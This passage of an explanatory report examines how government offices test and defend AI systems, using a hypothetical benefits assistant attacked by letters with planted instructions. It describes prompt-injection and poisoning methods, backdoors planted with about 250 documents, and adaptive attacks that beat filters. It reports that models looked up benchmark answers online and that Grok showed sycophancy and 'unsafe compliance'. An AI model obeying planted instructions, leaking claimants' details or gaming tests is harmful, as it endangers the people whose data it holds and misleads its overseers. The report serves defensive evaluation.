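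Access matters even more here. Smith and colleagues want testers to see the training data, the code that prepares it and the choices the developers made, because these are hard to reconstruct from the finished system. Testers who don't have the weights should report how many queries their attacks needed, because an attack that takes 50,000 queries is a small threat if the only way to query the model is to file a claim.

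To test for poisoning, the firm tampers with a copy of the training data, retrains a copy of the model and measures how many altered examples it takes to change the results. If a few dozen are enough, and claimants write the examples, then claimants could manipulate the model. To test for leaks, the firm checks whether an attacker could tell which records were in the training data more often than by guessing.

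Smith and colleagues also tell testers to check the files around the model. Someone with access to the server might replace the saved model or raise the score at which a claim goes to an investigator. If that threshold moved from 70 to 95, most fraud could pass without anyone fooling the model.

Unlike a language model, a finished predictive model normally gives the same form the same score every time. Testers therefore learn no more from submitting one form 25 times than from submitting it once, and they need many different claims. Judging whether an attack worked is also easier than with a language model, because testers only have to check whether the score falls below the threshold.

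### Withheld test data

A test becomes less useful once developers or their models have seen it. NIST reports that CAISI reviewed the records of agents that attempted a public set of 40 hacking exercises and found that GPT-5 had looked up solutions online three times and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so once. The models submitted the correct answers, so they would have received credit if reviewers had checked only the scores and not read the records.

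In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary testbed that keeps its data hidden from the developers whose models it tests. Organisations can contribute a private dataset and a task to perform on it, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and scores them all in the same way. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises to publish results with measures of uncertainty.

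AITE started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough protection to hold sensitive but unclassified government data, but it has not set dates for its four phases.

The programme measures how well models perform, and its road map doesn't mention attacks. A benefits agency could perhaps offer it a set of invented letters, some with planted instructions, if NIST agreed to run such a task. Keeping the letters secret would stop developers from preparing for them. But a fixed set of letters would not adapt to a model's defences as a determined attacker would.

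### What a pass shows

Suppose the firm sends the benefits assistant 300 hostile letters, and six get it to reveal an address. The measured rate is 2%, but another 300 letters would probably give a slightly different figure. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95 times out of 100. Here the interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. It is worth reporting because an attacker who sent 100 letters would have roughly a 50% chance of getting at least one address at the lower rate, and a 99% chance at the higher rate.

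With fewer trials, the range of plausible success rates can be very wide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%. The two institutes called their findings preliminary and said the model's overall score was less certain because it came from a single benchmark. Their assessment measured how well Kimi K3 attacks other systems, not how well it resists attack. The NIST findings on a newer model, GLM-5.3, reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, also measured the model's ability to attack.

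Now suppose none of the 300 letters works. The true rate may still be above zero, so the testers work out how high it could be before 300 failures in a row became surprising. They solve

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

and get a *p* of almost exactly 1%. This is the 95% upper bound. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials.

At a success rate of 1%, the upper bound, an attacker who sends 100 letters has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that 100 letters have less than a 5% chance, the firm would need about 5,840 trials without a failure by the assistant. The firm could run that many with an automated attacker and a copy of the system, but not realistically with two people writing letters by hand.

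Even 5,840 clean trials would be weaker evidence than the calculations imply, because both assume that attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same. Suppose that one wording in 50 always works on the assistant and the other 49 never do, so the average success rate is 2%. Someone who sends 100 letters with randomly chosen wordings has an 87% chance of at least one success, as the formula predicts, but someone who sends 100 copies of one letter has a 2% chance. Similarly, if the firm made its 300 test letters by lightly editing ten originals, it may have run closer to ten independent trials than 300, and the upper bound for ten clean trials is 26%.

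Attackers also learn, which raises *p*. In the competition, the total number of successes grew fairly steadily with the number of attempts, but for several models it began to climb faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found an effective strategy by then and reused it. Attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. By comparison, one in 200 of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded. A fraudster who finds a letter that works will send it again, and the office's 0.5% rate will no longer describe the fraudster's chance of success.

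The upper bound also covers only attacks like the ones the testers used. Running the older AgentDojo attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of times would have narrowed the interval around a success rate near 11%, but it would not have revealed that a purpose-built attack succeeded 81% of the time.

If all 300 of the firm's letters fail, the office has learned that these testers found no way in during the time they had, and that similar letters probably work less than 1% of the time. How reassuring this is depends on the testers. If two experienced people knew the standing instructions and spent four weeks changing their approach after each failure, the office has reasonable evidence that a casual attacker will fail. A junior consultant who pasted in 300 old attacks in an afternoon could report the same score, but it would be weaker evidence. The report should state who did the testing, how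 long they spent, what they knew and how many distinct approaches they tried.

A single letter that works is much stronger evidence, because it proves that the attack is possible on that version of the assistant, however many other letters failed. The firm can also send it again to measure how reliably it works.

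## Which countermeasures specialists recommend

Once a test letter has made the benefits assistant reveal an address, the firm has to recommend what the office should change. It could suggest a different model, more training for the current one, a filter on incoming letters, fewer permissions or closer monitoring. Government agencies have published a lot of advice on all of these, but they seldom measure how much a countermeasure helps, so most of the measurements come from researchers.

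### Choosing and sourcing the model

The simplest recommendation is to use a model that resists attack better. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. An office can compare models cheaply if CAISI or another tester has published results. But the results apply only to the versions and attacks tested, and the supplier's next update may make them outdated.

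Such comparisons are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. Specialists recommend guarding against poisoning and tampering by checking provenance, which means finding out where a model and its training data came from and who has changed them since. The most detailed advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI, CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

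Specialists describe an attack in which someone buys expired domains that a training set still lists. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and for one large image collection it could cost as little as $60. As a countermeasure, whoever compiles the list can publish a hash, or fingerprint, of each item so that developers can discard anything that has changed. The check requires few resources, but it also discards pages their owners have innocently updated.

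A hash doesn't help if the content was already bad when the dataset's compiler computed the hash. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, and attackers who edited pages just before they were copied could poison as much as 6.5% of the site. Text that developers gather by crawling the open web has no trusted original to compare with. NSA and its partners advise organisations not to use such text if they can't check it. An agency that followed this advice strictly could hardly rent a commercial language model, since developers train nearly all of them partly on crawled text. In practice, the agency has to rely on the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, which doesn't rule out a well-hidden backdoor.

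By checking the signature on a model's weights, the agency can detect at almost no cost whether anyone has altered the file since the developer signed it, but not whether the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

CISA covered downloaded models in a guide it issued to federal agencies on 30 July 2026. An agency can judge the security of ordinary open-source software by reading its code. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* reports that CISA thinks "open source" models need different treatment, because their licences don't require developers to reveal enough to judge them by. If the training data and process are hidden, agencies should treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*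 (2026). An American agency that downloaded BART, as DWP did in Britain, would therefore have to ask what text Facebook had trained it on.

CISA and its G7 partners have also listed what a supplier's "bill of materials" for an AI system should record. CyberMaterial's *CISA Releases AI SBOM Guidance* mentions models, datasets, software components and dependencies. The guidance doesn't require suppliers to provide this information, but a buyer can ask for it. If a dataset is later found to be poisoned, an agency that has the bill of materials can at least check whether its model was trained on that dataset.

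### Hardening the model

Adversarial training is the main way to make a model itself harder to fool. In ordinary training, developers adjust the weights to reduce the model's average loss on the examples. In adversarial training, they reduce its loss on the worst altered version of each example:

minimise over *θ*: average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r* of loss(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *δ* for a change no larger than *r*. At each step, the developers attack their own model to find the most damaging change, then train the model to give the right answer anyway. This can require several times as much computing, on top of the losses in accuracy and fairness described earlier. It also protects mainly against the kind of change the developers trained on, so a face matcher that withstands tiny changes to pixels may still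 accept a man in a wig.

Developers can similarly train a language model on letters with planted instructions that it should ignore. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends simulated environments and artificially generated attacks for this training. Such training probably explains part of the gap between the best and worst models, though developers publish too little for anyone to be sure. It doesn't make a model safe against new attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted most of the older AgentDojo attacks but failed against most of those that CAISI and its British partners designed for it.

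NSA and its partners suggest countering poisoning by removing statistical outliers before training and adding more clean data, so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Adding clean data now looks doubtful as a defense for language models. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so a subtler one might need more documents.

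Differential privacy protects the training data. Suppose two datasets, *D* and *D′*, are identical except that one includes a particular person's record. A training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

In this formula, *δ* is a very small probability, unrelated to the *δ* above. The developers limit how much any one record can change the weights, and they add random noise, so that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that record.

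The guarantee depends heavily on *ε*. If *δ* is zero, whatever an attacker learns from the model can multiply the odds that a neighbour's record was in the training set by at most *e*^*ε*. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance can therefore become at most *e*^*ε* / (1 + *e*^*ε*) confident, which is 73% for an *ε* of 1 and 99.97% for an *ε* of 8. When a supplier advertises differential privacy, the buyer needs to know *ε* to judge how much protection it gives.

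Adding more noise lowers *ε* but usually makes the model less accurate. The privacy guarantee is also weaker for someone with many records in the data, such as a claimant who has written thirty letters. And it covers only what the model learned in training. If the benefits assistant opens a claimant's file to answer a letter, differential privacy does not stop the assistant from copying her address into the reply.

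### Screening inputs and outputs

The office can also try to catch a hostile letter before the assistant acts on it. A program can look for hidden text, such as white lettering in a PDF. A second model can judge whether the letter contains instructions aimed at a machine. The office's software can put markers around the letter, or between all its words, to indicate to the assistant that the text is data. Another filter can check the assistant's reply for things it shouldn't contain, such as an address from a different file.

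These countermeasures work against many attacks. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that placing markers only around the text roughly halved the success rate of planted instructions in their tests, while marking or encoding the text throughout cut it from over 50% to under 2%. If a filter reduced a hostile letter's chance of success from 2% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent letters would succeed would fall from 87% to 18%.

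One drawback of the filter is false alarms. Suppose the office receives 5,000 letters a day, the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, and one hostile letter arrives each week. Staff would have to examine about 250 innocent letters each five-day week to find at most one hostile one, and after a month they might be dismissing flags without much thought.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that filters often use a small, cheap model, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that the filter can't decode but the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model would close that gap but make every request slower and more expensive.

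The agencies differ somewhat on how to filter. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which gives advice on connecting agents to other software, includes scanning for forbidden keywords among its checks on outputs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautions against blocking known bad phrases in inputs, because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. The NSA's check makes more sense for outputs with a fixed form, such as account numbers, which a program can recognise reliably. An instruction hidden in a letter could take almost any form.

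### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

In December 2025, David C argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Separating commands from data protects databases, but a language model has no equivalent separation. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Designers should assume that this will sometimes happen and restrict what the model can do with ordinary code, which the text of a letter can't override. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. In July 2023, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a warning from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), had already described a similar problem as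 an "intrinsic vulnerability".

The argument doesn't prove that a fix is impossible. A human clerk reads her manager's instructions and the public's letters with the same eyes, but she rarely obeys a letter telling her to send money to a stranger. Models have become better at refusing such instructions, and someone may build one that handles instructions and data through separate channels. David C allows for a fix by writing about current models and saying only that there is a "good chance" the problem will last.

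Attempts to fix the model or filter its input have mostly failed so far. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including Microsoft's marking method and several filters. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

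Other researchers have had better results by leaving the model unchanged and redesigning the system around it. David C points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, who split the job between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted material and can return values, such as a date or a name, but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a policy. A planted instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan. On AgentDojo, the protected agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one.

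*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several such designs and claims "provable resistance to prompt injection" for them. In the simplest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. This is progress, but it supports the British argument more than it refutes it, because the proofs cover only what the system can do, and the model remains as easy to confuse as before.

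The designs work well when a trusted user decides what should happen, for example by asking an assistant to book a meeting. They are less suited to the benefits office, where the content of a letter determines whether the assistant should record a certificate or a new address. The office could define fixed steps for each kind of request, but a sentence planted in the letter could still get the assistant to choose the wrong kind. It could also make a summary misleading without triggering any forbidden action.

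### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. ASD's ACSC and its partners show why it is needed with a hypothetical purchasing agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from the agent's own account.

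Specialists recommend that each agent have its own account and cryptographic keys, and that its permissions be checked at every action, not just when it starts. The agent should get credentials for its most powerful actions that expire soon afterwards. Separate accounts let investigators see which agent did what. They also prevent one stolen key from giving access to everything.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format that models' software uses to request data and actions from other programs. NSA describes a case in which a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, received blanket access to a user's private and public projects. Malicious tools could then copy private material into a public project. With narrower permissions that let the connector read only public projects, the same attack would have exposed no private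 material.

The agencies give no figures for how much least privilege reduces successful attacks. The case for it rests mostly on logic, which is sound because a model can't misuse a permission it doesn't have, whatever instructions a letter contains, unless the software that enforces the permission is flawed. For example, a tool for testing connections that use the protocol accepted unverified input, and attackers could use it to run their own code until developers fixed the tool.

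Restricting a model's privileges makes it less useful. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion that a model reading material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Its author acknowledged that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. Anyone can post a letter to the benefits office, so under this rule the assistant could sort letters but not open claimants' files or change records. This would make it similar to DWP's real tools.

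Where an agent keeps a dangerous permission, specialists recommend that a person approve its use. ASD's ACSC and its partners want the designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Approval takes staff time, and hurried people approve actions without reading them. A hijacked agent may also write the summary that the approver relies on. Ordinary software should therefore show the approver the original document next to the exact proposed change.

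Approvals can also go out of date. In one demonstration the NSA describes, a malicious connector presented harmless instructions when the user installed it and switched to harmful ones after its second use. It then caused the user's software to expose WhatsApp messages. The five-nation guidance recommends a list of approved tools and versions, but this would help only if the software checked the list every time the agent used a tool.

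The five-nation guidance also suggests having a second agent check the first one's tasks, and requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. This is in tension with the British advice to rely on safeguards that are not language models, even though the NCSC helped to write both. A second model adds some protection, but if it reads the same letter, the same attack may work on it. In the Gray Swan competition, the attacks that beat the best-defended model often worked on the others too.

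### Logging, monitoring and re-testing

No combination of these countermeasures stops every attack, so the office also needs to detect attacks that succeed. The NSA recommends logging every use of a tool with its exact parameters and the identities involved, but many systems built on the protocol log little or nothing. The five-nation guidance adds that agents should not be able to write to the logs, since a hijacked agent could otherwise erase the record of its actions.

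Monitoring can reveal an attack before it succeeds. Attackers usually have to refine their method, as David C notes, so a series of failed requests to the database may be an early sign. But agents' logs are very long and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find. At the benefits office, the logs would also contain claimants' letters and medical details, so the office would have another store of sensitive data to protect.

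For models that an agency retrains, NSA and its partners offer the rule of thumb that slow changes in accuracy more likely mean the world has changed, while sudden ones suggest an attack. An attacker could exploit this by adding a few bad examples to the training data each month. NSA and its partners also advise retesting the model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, which gives the agency a chance to catch any damage before it uses the new version.

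Detection is most useful when staff can undo the damage. The five-nation guidance recommends keeping earlier versions so that operators can return to one that worked. An office can restore old bank details and perhaps recover a payment, but it can't undo the disclosure of someone's address to a violent man.

### How far the agencies agree

All the agencies recommend limiting access, but none promises a complete solution. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises a paper by the French and German cyber agencies that also calls for transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. "Zero trust" means checking every request, even from inside the organisation's network.

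BSI's own guide of November 2025 leans more towards countermeasures that a developer can install. It calls prompt injection "evasion attacks", which can confuse readers of NIST's catalogue. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), BSI checked that each countermeasure is already available in tools or software libraries, and it supplied a checklist for companies and public authorities. A small agency could start on these countermeasures sooner than on a redesign. But several are filters and structured prompts, the kind of defence that adaptive attackers have beaten, and Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* notes that the countermeasures do not guarantee immunity.

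Specialists differ most sharply on what agencies should let AI agents do. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The French and German agencies accept critical decisions if a person supervises them. The five-nation guidance isn't entirely consistent, since it also describes how to approve high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. The low-risk limit probably makes most sense as a starting rule, with the approvals as a fallback for organisations that break it.

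### The benefits office, one countermeasure at a time

Under the five-nation rule, the office shouldn't run its assistant as an agent, because the assistant reads medical certificates and changes bank details. The same agencies advise organisations to consider simpler solutions first. The office could let claimants log in and enter new bank details on a secure form, without using a model. It might still keep the assistant because many of its claimants write letters.

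Switching to a better model might cut a hostile letter's chance of success from 2% to 0.5%. Someone who sent 100 letters would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The office could then ask the supplier for a bill of materials and a signed statement about the training data. This would make careless sourcing less likely, but the office would still have no way to detect a backdoor that the supplier had missed. The office could also forbid the supplier to train on claimants' letters. That would remove one way their details could leak, but the assistant would still read those details in the files every day.

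A filter on incoming letters would stop crude attempts, but a sender who kept rewording the letter might get past it. The office would also need someone to deal with false alarms.

At present the assistant searches for the right file itself. The most valuable change for the woman hiding from her former partner would be to have an ordinary program read the claim number from the letter and give the assistant only that file, so that no letter could make it open any other. The remaining risk is that her former partner knows her claim number and writes in her name. The office could send replies only to the address on file, but he might first write to change that address.

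Address changes therefore need as much protection as bank details. The office should remove the assistant's permission to change either and let it prepare the change for a caseworker, who sees the original letter. Before saving the change, the caseworker would contact the claimant using details already on file. If the office handles 100 such changes a day and each takes three minutes, the checks would take five hours of staff time a day. Contacting claimants would also stop many ordinary forgeries, which defences against prompt injection would miss because they contain no planted instructions. It would not stop someone who controls the claimant's phone.

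If the assistant had its own user account and full logs, staff could trace its actions. A simple rule could alert them when the same bank account appears on two unrelated claims. The first fraudulent payment might have gone out by then, and an alert would come too late to stop an address from leaking.

Finally, the office should keep every letter that fooled the assistant and resend them all after each update to the model, the standing instructions or the filter. This catches old weaknesses that return but not new ones, so the office would still need specialists to attack the system from time to time. It would also need a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates.

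The most serious attack that remains after these measures is a planted sentence that makes the assistant leave a medical certificate out of its summary, with no obvious sign that anything is missing. The office can't remove the assistant's permission to summarise, because that is what the assistant is for, so the only dependable protection is for a caseworker to open the file.

| Countermeasure | Attack it addresses | Evidence that it works | Main cost | Risk left at the benefits office |
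|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models before buying | Planted instructions, jailbreaks | Large measured differences between models | New tests for each version | A sender who keeps trying |
| Hashes, signatures and provenance records | Poisoning, tampered files | Reliably reveal later changes to a file | Low for files, high for web data | A backdoor that the supplier missed |
| Adversarial training | Evasion, planted instructions | Helps against attacks like those in training | Computation and some accuracy | New kinds of attack |
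| Differential privacy | Extraction of training data | A mathematical limit, if *ε* is low | Accuracy | Details in files the assistant reads |
| Screening inputs and outputs | Planted instructions, leaks | Good against known attacks, poor against adaptive ones | False alarms and delay | Reworded letters |
| Least privilege and separate accounts | Any attack that needs the agent to act | Strong in logic, but the agencies give no measurements | Less automation | Misleading summaries |
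| Human approval | Harmful or irreversible actions | Depends on whether staff read the originals | Staff time | Hurried caseworkers, a stolen phone |
| Logging, monitoring and rollback | Attacks under way or already successful | Helps investigators, but the agencies give no measurements | Storage, staff time and privacy | A leaked address |
| Re-testing after updates | Weaknesses that return with a new version | Catches attacks the office already knows | Testers' time | Attacks nobody has tried |

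## How a recommendation becomes a decision

Suppose the specialist firm tests the benefits assistant with 300 hostile letters, and six of them make it put another claimant's address in a reply. The firm recommends letting an ordinary program choose the file, so that the assistant can't search for others. The recommendation alone changes nothing, and the office's managers can still dispute the finding, postpone the repair or ask the authorising official to accept the risk.

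The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of the steps that follow. The Pentagon made it binding on some of its software teams in 2026. It doesn't bind civilian offices, but it adapts the NIST risk management framework that civilian agencies also use, so a civilian office would go through much the same process.

### One finding, step by step

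The firm has to give the office evidence that someone else can check: the six letters, the assistant's replies, the logs, and the exact version of the model and its standing instructions. Without the version, the supplier could reply that it had since updated the model, and nobody could test whether the update had helped. The firm also resends each letter to measure how often it works. The best one might work in 20 of 50 attempts.

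The finding then needs a severity rating. For ordinary software, a scanner usually takes the rating from a public list of known flaws, but no list has an entry for this letter, so someone has to judge how severe it is. The firm calls the finding critical because the best letter works 40% of the time and nobody can undo a leaked address. A manager might call it moderate because only 2% of the letters worked. Under the Pentagon's guide, administrators have to keep working on a system when a scan produces a high or critical finding, so the rating should come from the assessor and not from the manager who wants to launch.

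The assessor puts the finding, the rating and the recommended countermeasure in a report to the authorising official, and the office can add its objections alongside. If the office can't finish the repair at once, it also writes a plan of action and milestones, which is a dated list of weaknesses and what the office will do about each. The entry for this finding might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
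|---|---|
| Weakness | A letter can make the assistant reveal another claimant's address (6 of 300 test letters; the best worked 20 times in 50) |
| Severity | Critical |
| Until the repair | File search stays off, and caseworkers open files themselves |
| Repair | A program reads the claim number and passes on only that file, within six weeks |
| Person responsible | The system owner, by name |
| Re-test | The same firm, within two weeks of the repair |

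The authorising official can now wait for the repair, restrict the assistant, accept the risk or refuse to let the assistant run. Under the guide, if the team can't fix a high or critical finding before launch, the official must either refuse the launch or justify it in the plan and note the remaining risks. DoD also allows an authorisation with conditions when steps were skipped or evidence is missing.

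Restriction looks best here. If opening a file takes a caseworker 30 seconds and the office gets 3,000 letters a day, turning off the search would add 25 hours of staff work a day for six weeks, which an office of that size can probably manage. Accepting the risk would save those hours, but until the repair was ready, anyone could use a letter to look for a woman in hiding.

Then the firm tests again. DoD tells data engineers to re-test a repaired model to make sure the changes haven't harmed its work. That test might show that the new program misreads claim numbers in bad handwriting, but not whether hostile letters still succeed. So the firm also has to resend the six letters and try to beat the repair, perhaps with a letter that quotes two claim numbers. If the program never passes on a second file, whatever the letter contains, that is better evidence that the repair works than a few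 hundred more hostile letters that fail, because the limit depends on ordinary code and not on the model's behaviour.

Once the assistant is running, the guide calls for monitoring and for a review of its security controls at least once a year. An official may decide against monitoring but must justify this in the plan and in a formal exception to policy.

### What changes for a model

The Pentagon grants authorisation to operate to the computers and software that host a model, not to the model itself. The guide calls these the infrastructure layer. A team assesses the model separately and adds the evidence to the layer's file, including where the model came from, its training background, and the scan and test results. Other parts of the department can reuse this evidence, but each new official has to check that it fits the new use.

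Adding a model to an authorised system typically does not require a new authorisation. Cybersecurity staff have to check that the model won't bring unacceptable risk, and the official decides whether to reopen the authorisation decision. This is sensible for most components, but if the supplier replaced the language model in the benefits assistant, the logins, permissions and network would look the same, while letters that failed against the old model might work against the new one. Staff who checked only those three things would report no change in risk.

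DoD admits there is no general answer to how much evidence is enough. Teams have to agree with the official on what each stage must establish before the model moves to the next, and decide before launch what will trigger retraining. The department's officials are accountable for risk, not for the model's performance, but they are supposed to consider its performance.

A change in risk should lead to a new authorisation. The guide also recommends checking, at least at every re-authorisation, whether the system's outputs now include kinds of data that need stronger protection. The benefits office would be safer if it wrote more specific triggers into the original decision: a new model or version, new standing instructions, a new permission, a new kind of file, a hostile letter that gets through, or another agency's report of a weakness in the same model. The office could easily overlook another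 agency's report, since nothing in its own system would have changed.

### The Grok evaluations

The best-known American case of specialists warning about a model concerns xAI's chatbot Grok. Much of what the public knows about it comes from *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, a Wall Street Journal article published on 27 February 2026 that relies heavily on unnamed sources. Other outlets and a senator have repeated its findings, but they cite the same article, so they don't confirm it.

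According to unnamed sources, the NSA reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in others, including Anthropic's Claude. The review is classified, and nobody has said publicly what the concerns were. The review reportedly deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The Pentagon's AI office also declined to pursue Grok under the Biden administration, reportedly because xAI did too little red teaming of its own, the origins of Grok's training data were hard to trace, and its safeguards were weak.

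Part of GSA's record on Grok is public. In August 2025, after Grok gave antisemitic answers, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency was measuring Grok, not putting it into operation. GSA's testers tried to reproduce the fault in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and find its cause. They sent their results to the chief data officer's office, which decided that staff could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. That September, GSA announced a deal offering Grok to agencies for 42 cents until March 2027. GSA (2025) described versions aligned with FedRAMP's and the Pentagon's cloud security requirements as an upgrade. GSA still left Grok off USAi because safety testing was continuing, according to Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*.

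By February 2026 a GSA team had sent the agency's leaders a much less favourable report. The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff* quotes the report as saying that Grok 4 "does not meet the safety and alignment expectations required for general federal ...". The testers also called it sycophantic and thought its failures showed a "tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, a hostile retelling of the Journal's article, says that GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, passed on a warning that reached the White House, and that the president's chief of staff called a senior xAI executive.

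GSA's two conclusions may be compatible. "Unguarded" presumably means without protective standing instructions, and a model that fails in that state may still be acceptable for a particular job if given careful instructions. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a security company, independently found Grok 4 easy to jailbreak without such instructions and noticeably worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same condition. GSA's testers may also have found new faults after September. Outsiders would need both sets of results to know whether either explanation is right.

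The Pentagon went ahead with Grok in January 2026. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the chatbot would go live inside the department that month, days after an international outcry over sexualised fake images it had made of real people. The team led by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. Johnson resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. He didn't confirm this, and referred the reporters to a post praising his team.

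Neither agency's reply addressed the findings. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs federal purchasing at GSA, said the agency evaluates models rigorously, had "followed established procedures" and would keep Grok on its schedule. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI. Musk and xAI did not respond. In a 15 March letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth what testing the department had done and how it had addressed each concern from the NSA, GSA and Johnson.

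Grok's military use then grew. In June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn court statement that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) reports that the government was using the statement to defend an xAI data centre against a pollution lawsuit, so Stanley had a reason to stress how useful Grok was. On 31 August, seven months later than Hegseth had announced, Grok joined GenAI.mil, the department's portal for more than three million staff and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's top security level for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data. That level mainly concerns where the department keeps its data and who can reach it, so it is weak evidence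 about the model itself, as is a FedRAMP authorisation.

Civilian agencies showed less interest in Grok. Among more than 400 entries in the 2025 federal inventory that named a supplier, three involved xAI or Grok and 234 involved OpenAI's models, according to Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*. The security concerns may be one reason. Others may be that Grok arrived late and that many offices already had Microsoft's Copilot.

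### Sorting the findings

An authorising official needs to sort complaints about Grok by kind, because each kind calls for a different response. Critics and reporters often list them all together.

| Finding or event | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NSA concerns that other models didn't raise | Security | Unnamed people; details classified |
| Greater susceptibility to "data poisoning" | Security, if the term is accurate | Unnamed reviewers |
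| Too little red teaming by xAI, training data hard to trace | Security | Unnamed people |
| Unsafe compliance without standing instructions | Mainly safety | Quotation from GSA's report; a similar vendor test |
| Antisemitic answers and sexualised images | Safety | Public outputs |
| xAI accepts all lawful military uses, and Anthropic refuses | Political and contractual | Public statements |

The poisoning claim is the hardest to interpret. The Journal described it as manipulated or biased data corrupting the underlying data sets, which would mean tampering with Grok's training data. But GSA's testers use the model through a commercial cloud, so they can't alter that data. They may instead have found that Grok too readily accepts biased material in its input, a weakness closer to prompt injection. The two problems need different countermeasures because an agency can limit the material given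 to Grok, but only xAI can clean up the training data.

The safety findings are a reason to test Grok for hijacking, but they don't show that it was uniquely easy to jailbreak. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in spring 2026, and GAO agreed that its few trials couldn't be used to rank the four platforms.

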